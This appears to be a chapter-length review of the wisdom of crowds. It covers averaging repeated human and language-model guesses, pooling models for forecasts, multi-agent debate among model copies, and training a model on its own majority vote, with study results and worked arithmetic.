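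Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain the difference by "bracketing", where two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true value and their errors partly cancel. Suppose the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 10 and 20, and their average, 115, is off by 15, the average of the two errors. Guesses of 110 and 80 are also off by 10 and 20, but their average, 95, is off by only 5.

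Herzog and Hertwig tried to make people's two guesses bracket the true date more often. They had 101 students in Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Half of the students then had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The other half just guessed again. The gain in the table is how much averaging the two guesses reduced the error, as a share of the first guess's error.

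| Source of the second guess | Gain from averaging | Pairs that bracket the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, plain repeat | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first guess was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no benefit from the special instruction. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. In the plain-repeat group, a fifth of the second guesses were identical to the first and so counted as zero improvement, which made the median exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from about 131 years to 126. Herzog and Hertwig replied in *The crowd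 within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013). They accept that the advantage depends on the measure, but argue that the instruction was meant to get people to change their guesses. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses by one person helps a little. Neither recomputed the gain from averaging with another person's guess on the second measure, so the gap between 4.1 and 7.1 is uncertain too.

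A Dutch casino chain provided a much larger test when it held guessing contests at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015 with a prize of €100,000. Visitors saw a large container shaped like a champagne glass and used the casino's website to guess how many objects it held (Cosmos, *The voices outside your head make more sense than the ones inside*). In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used about 1.2 million of these guesses to confirm that averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, and that it helps more when time passes between guesses. But the average of many guesses by one person was barely more accurate than the average of two guesses by different people.

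Practice can remove even the small benefit of averaging one person's guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Twelve practice rounds with feedback made people much more accurate, but also made them give nearly the same answer every time. Averaging a trained person's guesses no longer helped, while averaging across people still did. Averaging also doesn't help when a language model's samples barely differ, and unlike the trained people's answers, the model's may be consistently wrong.

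### What arithmetic guarantees

Call the guesses x₁ to xₙ, their average x̄ and the true value t. Then

|x̄ − t| = |(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − t)| ≤ (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − t|.

The left side is the error of the average, and the right side is the average error of the individual guesses. The left side can't be larger because the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality). So averaging can never look harmful in an experiment that compares an average with the typical guess that went into it, and it will show some gain whenever two guesses lie on opposite sides of the true value.

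The median is instead guaranteed to be at least as accurate as half of the guesses. If it is too low, at least half of the guesses are at or below it and so miss by at least as much. The same holds in reverse if it is too high. The median's error can still be larger than the average error of the guesses. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 60, 60, 60, 100 and 100, the median misses by 40, while the guesses miss by 24 on average.

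It is more informative to check whether the combined guess beats the best single model and how much error remains. Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's guesses average 130, with a standard deviation of 20.

| Samples averaged | Standard error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 30.0 |

Only about 7% of this model's guesses fall below 100, too few to offset much of the error in the high ones. Averaging a hundred samples therefore reduces the error by only about 4%, but the usual 95% interval narrows to 126–134, around the wrong value, as it did for the bridge estimates earlier.

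### Thirty guesses at a cup of marbles

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models, all now old, to estimate quantities. Fifteen questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a shot glass, and the researchers filled the containers themselves to get the true counts. Another 15 asked for figures from 2023 or 2024, such as Ford's quarterly sales. The last 51 asked for Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C. The researchers drew 30 samples per question and compared the median with the mean, the most common answer, and the model's single answer at temperature 0.

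The median was usually the best of the four, mainly because some samples were absurd. When asked how many marbles a one-cup measure holds, which is 62, Mixtral-8x7B gave thirty different answers between 0 and 73,384, so there was no most common answer. The largest guess alone would add more than 2,400 to the mean, but the median was 81.

When the median of repeated answers was much more accurate than a single answer, it was often because single answers were very bad. On the container questions, Llama-3.1-70B's temperature-0 answers missed by 655% of the true value on average. Its medians missed by 49%, slightly better than the 57% for the median of a group of university students. GPT-4's medians of thirty samples missed by 100%, barely better than the 104% for its temperature-0 answers. On the other two sets of questions, GPT-4 gained nothing measurable, with errors of 8% and 5% either way.

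Each question gave the previous figure, for example Ford's sales in the same quarter a year earlier. Repeating that figure as the forecast gives an average error of about 8.5% over the 15 questions. The best medians in the study were 8% or 9% off, so repeated sampling only made the models about as accurate as repeating the previous figure.

Taking the median did not remove the Democratic lean shared by the election forecasts. Chuang and colleagues converted the state forecasts of one model, Llama-2-7B, into electoral votes. The medians gave Donald Trump 194 votes, which was closer to the 312 he won than the 176 from temperature-0 answers or the 148 from the most common answers, but all three methods predicted the wrong winner. The researchers call the cause of the lean an open question.

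### Three commercial models on eight tasks

Brenne and Meske (2026) tested more recent models in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, entering 960 prompts by hand. Five of their eight tasks were Fermi problems, which require a rough estimate of a large or obscure quantity. The other three were to predict an unnamed company's next share price or subscriber count from its past figures. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered every task 30 times. For a fourth batch, Brenne and Meske pooled ten new answers to each task from each model.

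Each cell below gives the average error of a single answer, then the error of the average of thirty answers, as percentages of the reference value.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average income | 18.8 → 14.3 | 28.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 5.8 | 16.3 → 13.0 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 135.2 → 126.3 | 420.6 → 403.1 | 41.6 → 40.7 | 109.5 → 72.1 |
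| Restaurant spending | 16.7 → 13.0 | 22.5 → 6.1 | 29.8 → 29.5 | 22.7 → 6.0 |
| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 42.2 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 13.1 | 88.0 → 85.8 | 51.1 → 41.7 |
| Daily blood donations | 20.1 → 9.4 | 17.2 → 1.1 | 64.7 → 54.8 | 34.6 → 15.8 |
| Share price, digital services | 17.6 → 15.0 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 13.9 → 13.8 | 13.3 → 11.0 |
| Share price, online retail | 17.7 → 15.9 | 25.9 → 25.6 | 22.6 → 22.6 | 16.9 → 15.0 |
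| Streaming subscribers | 0.9 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 0.9 |

The triangle inequality guarantees that the error of an averaged guess is no larger than the average error of the individual guesses, although Brenne and Meske present the consistent reduction in error as their most striking finding. The sizes of the reductions are more informative. On the median task, averaging removed 18% of the error for GPT-5, 37% for Gemini, 2% for Claude and 27% for the pool. Gemini gained most where its guesses fell on both sides of the reference value, as they did for blood donations.

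Averaging Claude's thirty guesses of the online retailer's share price did not reduce the error. The guesses averaged $143, while the true price was about $185. The error of the average can exactly match the average error of the individual guesses only if all thirty were too low. The guesses had a standard deviation of $6.61, so the standard error was about $1.20 and the average was more than 34 standard errors from the true price. The 90% confidence intervals that each prompt also asked for were more useful, since the average of Claude's intervals contained the true price. But stated intervals were not reliable in general. Depending on the model and task, between 23% and 100% of them contained the reference value.

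The pool beat all three models' own averages on only three of the eight tasks: restaurant spending and the two share prices. The share prices are doubtful evidence for pooling because all three models' averages were too low on both. Mixing those same answers would have produced an error between the best model's and the worst model's. The pool did better only because it used new answers, which were higher. On restaurant spending, GPT-5's average was too high and Claude's was too low, so their errors could cancel.

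A better argument for the pool is that the most accurate model changed from task to task, and a user would not have known beforehand which to trust. Compared separately with each of the three models, the pool had the smaller error on five of the eight tasks. Eight tasks are very few, however, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates, such as the one for rebuilding the New York subway from scratch, which has never been done.

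### What a second model adds

Averaging over models can reduce the fixed part of the error, which resampling one model leaves alone. Suppose each model's guesses centre on t + β + d, where β is an error that all the models share and d is the model's own error. Let d have mean zero and variance τ² across models and be independent between them, and let the guesses of any one model scatter around its centre with variance σ². With m models and n samples from each,

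expected squared error = β² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn).

Drawing more samples from the same models shrinks only the last term, while adding more models shrinks the last two. Neither changes β, which was probably large for the retailer's share price, where all three models predicted too little growth.

In the earlier example, suppose a user takes 50 samples from the model centred on 130 and the other 50 from a second model with the same scatter. If the second model centres on 80, the combined average will be near 105 and the error near 5. If it centres on 120, the average will be near 125, which is better than the first model alone but worse than the second. If it also centres on 130, the average will stay near 130.

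### Forecasts from pooled models

The yes-or-no polls in the previous section left out each model's estimate of how likely an event was. Averaging probabilities keeps that information. Researchers usually grade such forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

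An early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), put 31 questions from a public forecasting tournament to twelve models, three times each, within two days of each question opening. The models' median forecast scored 0.20 (lower is better), close to the 0.19 scored by the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. Thirty-one questions were too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so the models' median did not beat the best single model, although it beat nine of the twelve.

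The models also leaned towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. The pooled forecast still overpredicted events in Schoenegger and colleagues' calibration results, although they suggest that taking the median counteracted this bias. Pooling can improve the score by reducing scattered errors while leaving a shared bias in place.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeated the exercise with 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. Many of the events had happened before some models' training data ended, and accuracy on such questions was 5 to 26 percentage points higher, presumably because the training data included the outcomes. Douven therefore based the main comparison on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training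 data ended.

On these questions, the plain average of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Douven then trained two programs on 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. A simple weighted formula scored 0.241, slightly better than always answering 50%, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model, so every model on its own scored worse than 0.25.

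Douven attributes the improvement to models with unusual errors. A model's learned weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none with its accuracy. This explanation is consistent with the formula above, but with 15 models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Part of the improvement may come from less extreme forecasts. Douven found that a formula using only two models, which converts the difference between their forecasts back into a probability, scored 0.243 on the clean questions. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because the learned combinations were also better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't. They reached AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.66, while the plain average scored 0.50,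 which is no better than chance.

Human traders did far better than the models. Over the 208 questions in the original set, the models' plain average scored 0.266, while the market's prices on the date when the newest model's training data ended scored 0.132 (lower is better). When each model was compared with market prices on the date its own training data ended, the models' scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes of some questions, which should have helped them, so the gap on new events may be wider.

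Douven reconciles this with the earlier study by comparing how the human forecasts were produced. A tournament median combines separate forecasts, much like a pool of models, whereas market traders respond to news and to each other's bets. The models also worked under different conditions. Schoenegger and colleagues gave theirs background information and detailed rules for deciding each question, and three of the twelve could search the web. Douven's models saw a one-sentence statement with a date, had to think briefly, and could not search for news.

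## Discussion in human groups and among copies of one model

The people and models in the previous section made their guesses without talking to each other. Discussion can improve a group's answer, but it also gives the group a second way to agree on a mistake.

Members of a group may agree because they persuaded one another, as in an echo chamber, or because they all relied on the same misleading source before the discussion, like jurors who heard the same lying witness. In both cases, their agreement is little better as evidence than a single report. Collecting private answers before the discussion prevents mutual persuasion, but correcting a mistake that came from a shared source requires a different source.

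Separate samples from one model agree because they share a source. The echo-chamber comparison correctly describes how a user can be misled by counting repetition as confirmation. But it suggests the wrong remedy, since a secret ballot can't help samples that already answer separately. It also suggests the wrong motives. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people follow a crowd because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing, and separate samples can't have these motives.

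Copies of a model share a source, and when they read each other's answers, they also influence each other. Experiments on people show the effect of mutual influence alone.

### People who see each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people, in groups of twelve, factual questions about Switzerland. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, people saw either the group's average answer, all of the group's answers, or no answers.

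Lorenz and colleagues describe three effects of seeing other people's answers. The estimates became more alike, but the collective estimate did not become more accurate. The range of estimates narrowed, leaving the true value nearer its edge. People also became more confident, although their accuracy did not justify it.

A small example shows how the first two effects arise. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 90, 120, 150, 180 and 210, for an average of 150. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 120, 135, 150, 165 and 180. The average is still 150, but the range of guesses no longer includes the true value. The average individual error has fallen slightly, from 54 to 50. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar improvement in a game where people estimated proportions in groups of six. The median individual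 error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 once people had seen the others' guesses, and then to 9.8. A fall in individual error doesn't by itself mean that the group's average improved.

The result from Lorenz and colleagues conflicted with earlier work. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from the previous round.

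Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, offered an explanation based on who sees whose estimates. They asked people for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to work alone, in a decentralized network where everyone had the same number of connections, or in a centralized network where one person was connected to everyone else. Social influence made the group's estimate more accurate in decentralized networks and tended to make it less accurate in centralized ones.

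Decentralized groups improved because people with better first guesses changed them less. In the example, if the person who guessed 90 keeps that guess while the others move halfway to the average, the average falls from 150 to 144. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to get better estimates from biased crowds.

In a centralized network, the group's average depends heavily on the person in the middle. If the other four people move halfway towards someone who guessed 210, the average rises to 180. If they move halfway towards the person who guessed 90, it falls to 120, much closer to the truth. This helps to explain why the type of network alone doesn't determine whether influence improves the average. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom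 of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the first guesses are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps.

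People in these network experiments exchanged numbers without giving reasons, but Navajas and colleagues (2018) let people talk. They asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five discuss some of them and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Discussion made the members of each group agree, but the groups didn't hear each other, so their errors could still cancel. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) report in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that later experiments have repeated the result in other settings.

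### What happens in a debate round

Researchers call discussion among language models "multi-agent debate", even when nobody assigns the models opposing sides. A typical debate among three copies of one model works as follows.

1. Each copy answers the question and explains its reasoning without seeing the other answers.
2. The software writes a new prompt for each copy. It contains the question, that copy's previous answer and the other two copies' answers with their reasoning, and it asks for an updated answer.
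3. All three copies reply at the same time, so each is responding to the previous round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote over the latest answers.

In step 1, the copies differ only in their random choices of words, and their answers are independent for a given question. From step 2 onwards, each copy's prompt contains text from the others, so their answers are no longer independent in this way.

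Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, describe a mathematical model by Estornell and Liu that covers both the common source and the mutual influence. Let θ be a possible way of understanding the question. After reading the messages, a copy's belief in θ is proportional to

(belief in θ from the question alone) × P(message 1 | θ) × P(message 2 | θ) × …

Suppose a copy starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a wrong answer and doubles them after each message supporting that answer. After two such messages, the odds are 8 to 1. This would be reasonable if each message came from someone with separate evidence. But messages from other copies mostly reflect the model's tendency to give that answer, which the starting odds already included, so the copy is in effect counting its own bias three times.

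### How split groups become unanimous

Debate also gives each copy more time to think, which could change its answer even without influence from the other copies. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two effects. For each of three small open models, they ran three copies on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In one condition, the copies debated. In the other, called reflection, each copy revised its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers.

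| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous at round 12, reflection | 37% | 36% | 35% |
| Unanimous at round 12, debate | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Effective number of votes, reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective number of votes, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Unanimous and wrong, reflection | 6.6% | 11.8% | 3.6 points lower than debate |
| Unanimous and wrong, debate | 9.8% | 19.2% | 3.6 points higher than reflection |

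The first two rows cover only questions on which the copies disagreed at the start. The other rows cover questions with a reference answer and describe the state after three rounds.

Both a common source and discussion lower the effective number of votes. Three copies that never communicated were worth only 1.3 to 1.6 independent votes, because they shared a model and a question. Debate then reduced this to 1.07. By this measure, the common source reduced the group's independence more than the discussion did.

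When groups that began split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer on 73% to 83% of the questions, depending on the model. The majority's pull was fairly weak, since adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member would have matched the majority 67% of the time. A simple vote would have matched it every time. The debates sometimes overturned the majority, but they also made wrong majorities look more certain. For Qwen and Llama, when the initial majority was wrong, 76% of debates ended with all three copies agreeing on that wrong answer, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, without communication.

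Debate improved accuracy only slightly over a vote on the first answers. It added 1.2 points for both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma, while Llama's rise from 77.3% to 77.8% could be chance. These figures leave out questions on which the software could not read every copy's answer. Including them would make debate look about three points better than voting, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and the copies could write a readable one in later rounds.

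The agreement rate is also useless as a confidence score if 99% of groups end up unanimous, because unanimity then can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn in *From Debate to Decision* that a system that stops a debate as soon as everyone agrees can confidently commit to a wrong answer. Recording the votes before the discussion would preserve some of the information that is otherwise lost.

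To test when the answers changed, Batra and colleagues also interrupted copies that had just read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. Among copies that would go on to change their answers, 49% to 65% already gave the new one, compared with 13% to 35% in reflection. Much of the reasoning they wrote afterwards therefore came after the change it appeared to explain. The reasoning in the messages they read still had an effect, and for Qwen it moved the log-odds of the other copy's answer about twice as much as the bare answer did.

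A copy was also more likely to give an answer labelled as its own than the same answer labelled as another copy's, even though the copies had the same weights. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another copy's message as the receiving copy's own previous answer, without changing the wording, the odds of that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the message to another place in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% or less.

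### How much of debate's gain comes from voting

A debate usually ends in a vote, so comparing it with a single answer attributes the vote's effect to the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five copies of a model with a vote on five initial answers, across seven benchmarks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when every copy could read all the others' answers.

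| Benchmark | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of all seven | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On average, the vote alone did better than any form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer scored 62.0%, a vote 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. Debate was ahead on a few benchmarks, usually by a few points. Since Choi and colleagues tried nine versions of debate per model, some of these wins could be luck.

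Debate may have scored poorly partly because some answers were cut off. Batra and colleagues report that the length limit in this protocol cut off 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer. Choi and colleagues' results with a different Qwen model hint at a similar problem. On GSM8K, a single answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 75.7%, compared with 87.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but a vote raised the larger model's score to 94.3%. The larger model should not do worse than the smaller one on school mathematics, so the software may have failed to read many correct answers.

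Even without such problems, debate can cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose five copies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If a debate makes the copies agree without making any of them more accurate, the group is right only 60% of the time.

Choi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model of debate. Each copy has a tally for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its tally. After each round, it adds one to the tally of every answer it has just read. Say a copy's tallies total A, its probability of giving the correct answer is p, and it reads n answers that are each correct with the same probability p. On average, np of those answers are correct, so its expected new probability is

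(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

If the tally is 6 to 4 in favour of the correct answer, p is 0.6. Reading five answers might raise p to 0.73 or lower it to 0.4, but its average over all possible readings stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies also stayed roughly the same from round to round.

The proof assumes that the copies only count answers, so a sound argument for the correct answer has no more influence than a bad argument for a wrong one. The average can rise if the copies recognize better arguments, or fall if confident mistakes persuade them more easily. The theorem explains why counting answers adds nothing, but only experiments can show whether the arguments help.

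Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found mixed effects from debate among three copies of one model. Compared with a vote on the first answers, two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in six of nine combinations of model and test. Mistral-7B lost the most, falling from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU. The other three combinations gained less than three points each. Accuracy for the stronger GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every test, well within the uncertainty.

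Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debates. When they fixed a copy's answer as soon as it was correct, the average score rose to as much as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for an ordinary vote. This method requires knowing the correct answer, so the result shows what a checker could add. Two other methods, which pushed the copies towards the previous round's majority, raised the score to about 76%, slightly below the ordinary vote.

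### Clones and mixed groups

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues adapted the human discussion experiments to three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one task, the models looked at 14 photographs of a glass jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. Each group of three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number.

In groups with one model from each developer, the number the group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. The typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve measurably, whichever model they used. With 56 such groups per model, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect by odds of between roughly 4 to 1 and 6 to 1.

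The second task was to rate papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the human reviewers' decisions as the standard. On the 20 papers that clone groups rated, discussion again did not clearly help them, while mixed groups improved. This contrast is less certain than in the first task, because the mixed groups improved only modestly and Claude's clones also improved, though by a smaller amount that could easily be due to chance.

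These comparisons within groups are better evidence than the paper's most extreme p-values, which are as small as 2 × 10⁻⁸³. Those p-values come from tests on the averages of many groups, and the tests treat thousands of random selections from the same set of answers as new data.

The results fit the distinction between group members influencing one another and their answers having a common source. Copies of one model can exchange arguments, but those arguments draw on nearly the same knowledge. Different models are more likely to raise different points, though a mixed group can still be less accurate than copies of a better model. On the jar task, three copies of Gemini were more accurate than the mixed groups, even though discussion gave them no measurable benefit.

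### When discussion helps

Discussion has produced large gains on problems where an argument is easy to check. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. Most teams combined different models. The teams had to work out each character's type from the characters' statements, and they discussed one character at a time. Their combined answers were completely correct on 17% of the four-character puzzles before discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%.

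Some of this gain may come from the extra time to think, since no comparison group worked alone for as long. A stronger model also settled ties, but that can't explain why the individual models' average accuracy on the smaller puzzles rose from 35% to 77%. A contradiction in these puzzles is easy to confirm once someone points it out, unlike a misremembered date. Models that started in a wrong majority still usually failed to reach the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash later reached it 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one team.

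Messages can help one model and harm another. *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of the messages sent to Qwen3-4B corrected a wrong answer, while 1.2% turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered accuracy on average.

Copies of one model can also exchange new information if they have been given different material. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model. They compared a debate among the copies with a vote among three separate samples, the same number of which had been given the passage. The questions tested common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment.

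When one copy was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The other two copies could outvote the misinformed one, but in a debate it sometimes persuaded them. It had more chances to change their answers because it disagreed more often, though it wasn't unusually persuasive. The other copies adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

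With two or three misinformed copies, debate followed by a vote could score up to 24 points higher than a vote alone. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B gained from debate on all three kinds of question. Llama-3.3-70B gained only on some, and on common-sense questions it did worse with debate than with a vote alone.

If two of three copies answer wrongly because they were given false information, a majority vote overrides the third even if the third is right. In a discussion, the other two also receive the third copy's reasoning. On the common-sense questions, accurate information spread more easily than false information. One copy with a true passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of three such copies, while one copy with a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the harm of three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and GLM showed no difference on them.

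That can't explain the gains when all three copies were given the same false passage. The copies in a debate answered several times and the separate samples only once, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the question. Discussion also didn't restore most of the accuracy lost to the false passage. Debates among three copies given the passage were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single sample generated without it.

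A much simpler remedy was to add one sentence to the prompt warning that the additional information might be unreliable. When all three copies were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true.

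## Training a model on its own majority vote

A developer can train a model on its own votes by treating its most common answer to each question as correct. This makes the model more likely to give that answer in future samples, whether or not it is right. Discussion between copies of the model, by contrast, changes their answers only during that exchange.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called this test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. In mathematics, a program usually decides the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one. Zuo and colleagues used a vote instead:

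1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Samples that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. To save computation, only 32 of the 64 samples go on to the next step.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
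5. The updated model answers the next questions, and the process repeats. When a question comes up again, the new model votes on a new label.

"Test-time" means the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. In the main experiments, it went 80 times through the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

### The gains and where they come from

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a single sample before and after training. Each model was trained separately on each benchmark. AMC is another American mathematics competition, easier than the AIME.

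| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA, where four fixed options make it easier for wrong answers to coincide.

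Some of the improvement comes from teaching the model to give in one sample the answer it previously needed a vote to find. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) compares one sample from a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a vote of 16 samples from the untrained model. The vote scored higher on AIME 2024 (19.2% to 15.8%), but the trained model scored higher on MATH-500 (73.0% to 65.0%). Zuo and colleagues also found that training could beat the original model's vote. One reason is that practice on some problems helps the model with others, which then get better labels. Their 7-billion-parameter model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

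Another part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, less than the 36.3% it scored on the middle level. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easiest level, it scored 71.2% there, and its replies averaged 624 tokens. The untrained model had probably often failed to finish with a readable answer, and a model can learn to finish with one even from unreliable labels.

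### When a wrong label gives the right reward

If the correct answer is 18 but the majority vote produces the label 12, a sample that answers 25 gets no reward, just as it would with the real answer key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the samples, so few wrong samples matched a wrong label.

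The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were. About 13% of this model's samples were correct, so a program that gave every sample a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The model learns to repeat the answers that get a reward of 1, and on a question with a wrong label, all of those answers are wrong.

### How a wrong answer grows from 40% to 83%

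Suppose that 40% of a model's samples give one particular wrong answer, 30% give the right answer, and 30% are scattered over other wrong answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what an ideal update would do. If the most common answer has a share p of the samples, its new share is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, the update multiplies the favoured answer's weight by e, about 2.72, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. Here the favoured answer's weight becomes 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, the others still add up to 0.6, and 1.09/1.69 is 64%.

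| Updates | Favoured wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

The agreement rate rises from 40% to 93% while accuracy falls from 30% to 3%. The share of correct rewards on this question, the lucky hits, also falls from 30% to 3%, because only the scattered wrong answers receive the correct reward. If the answer that started at 40% had been correct, accuracy would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic.

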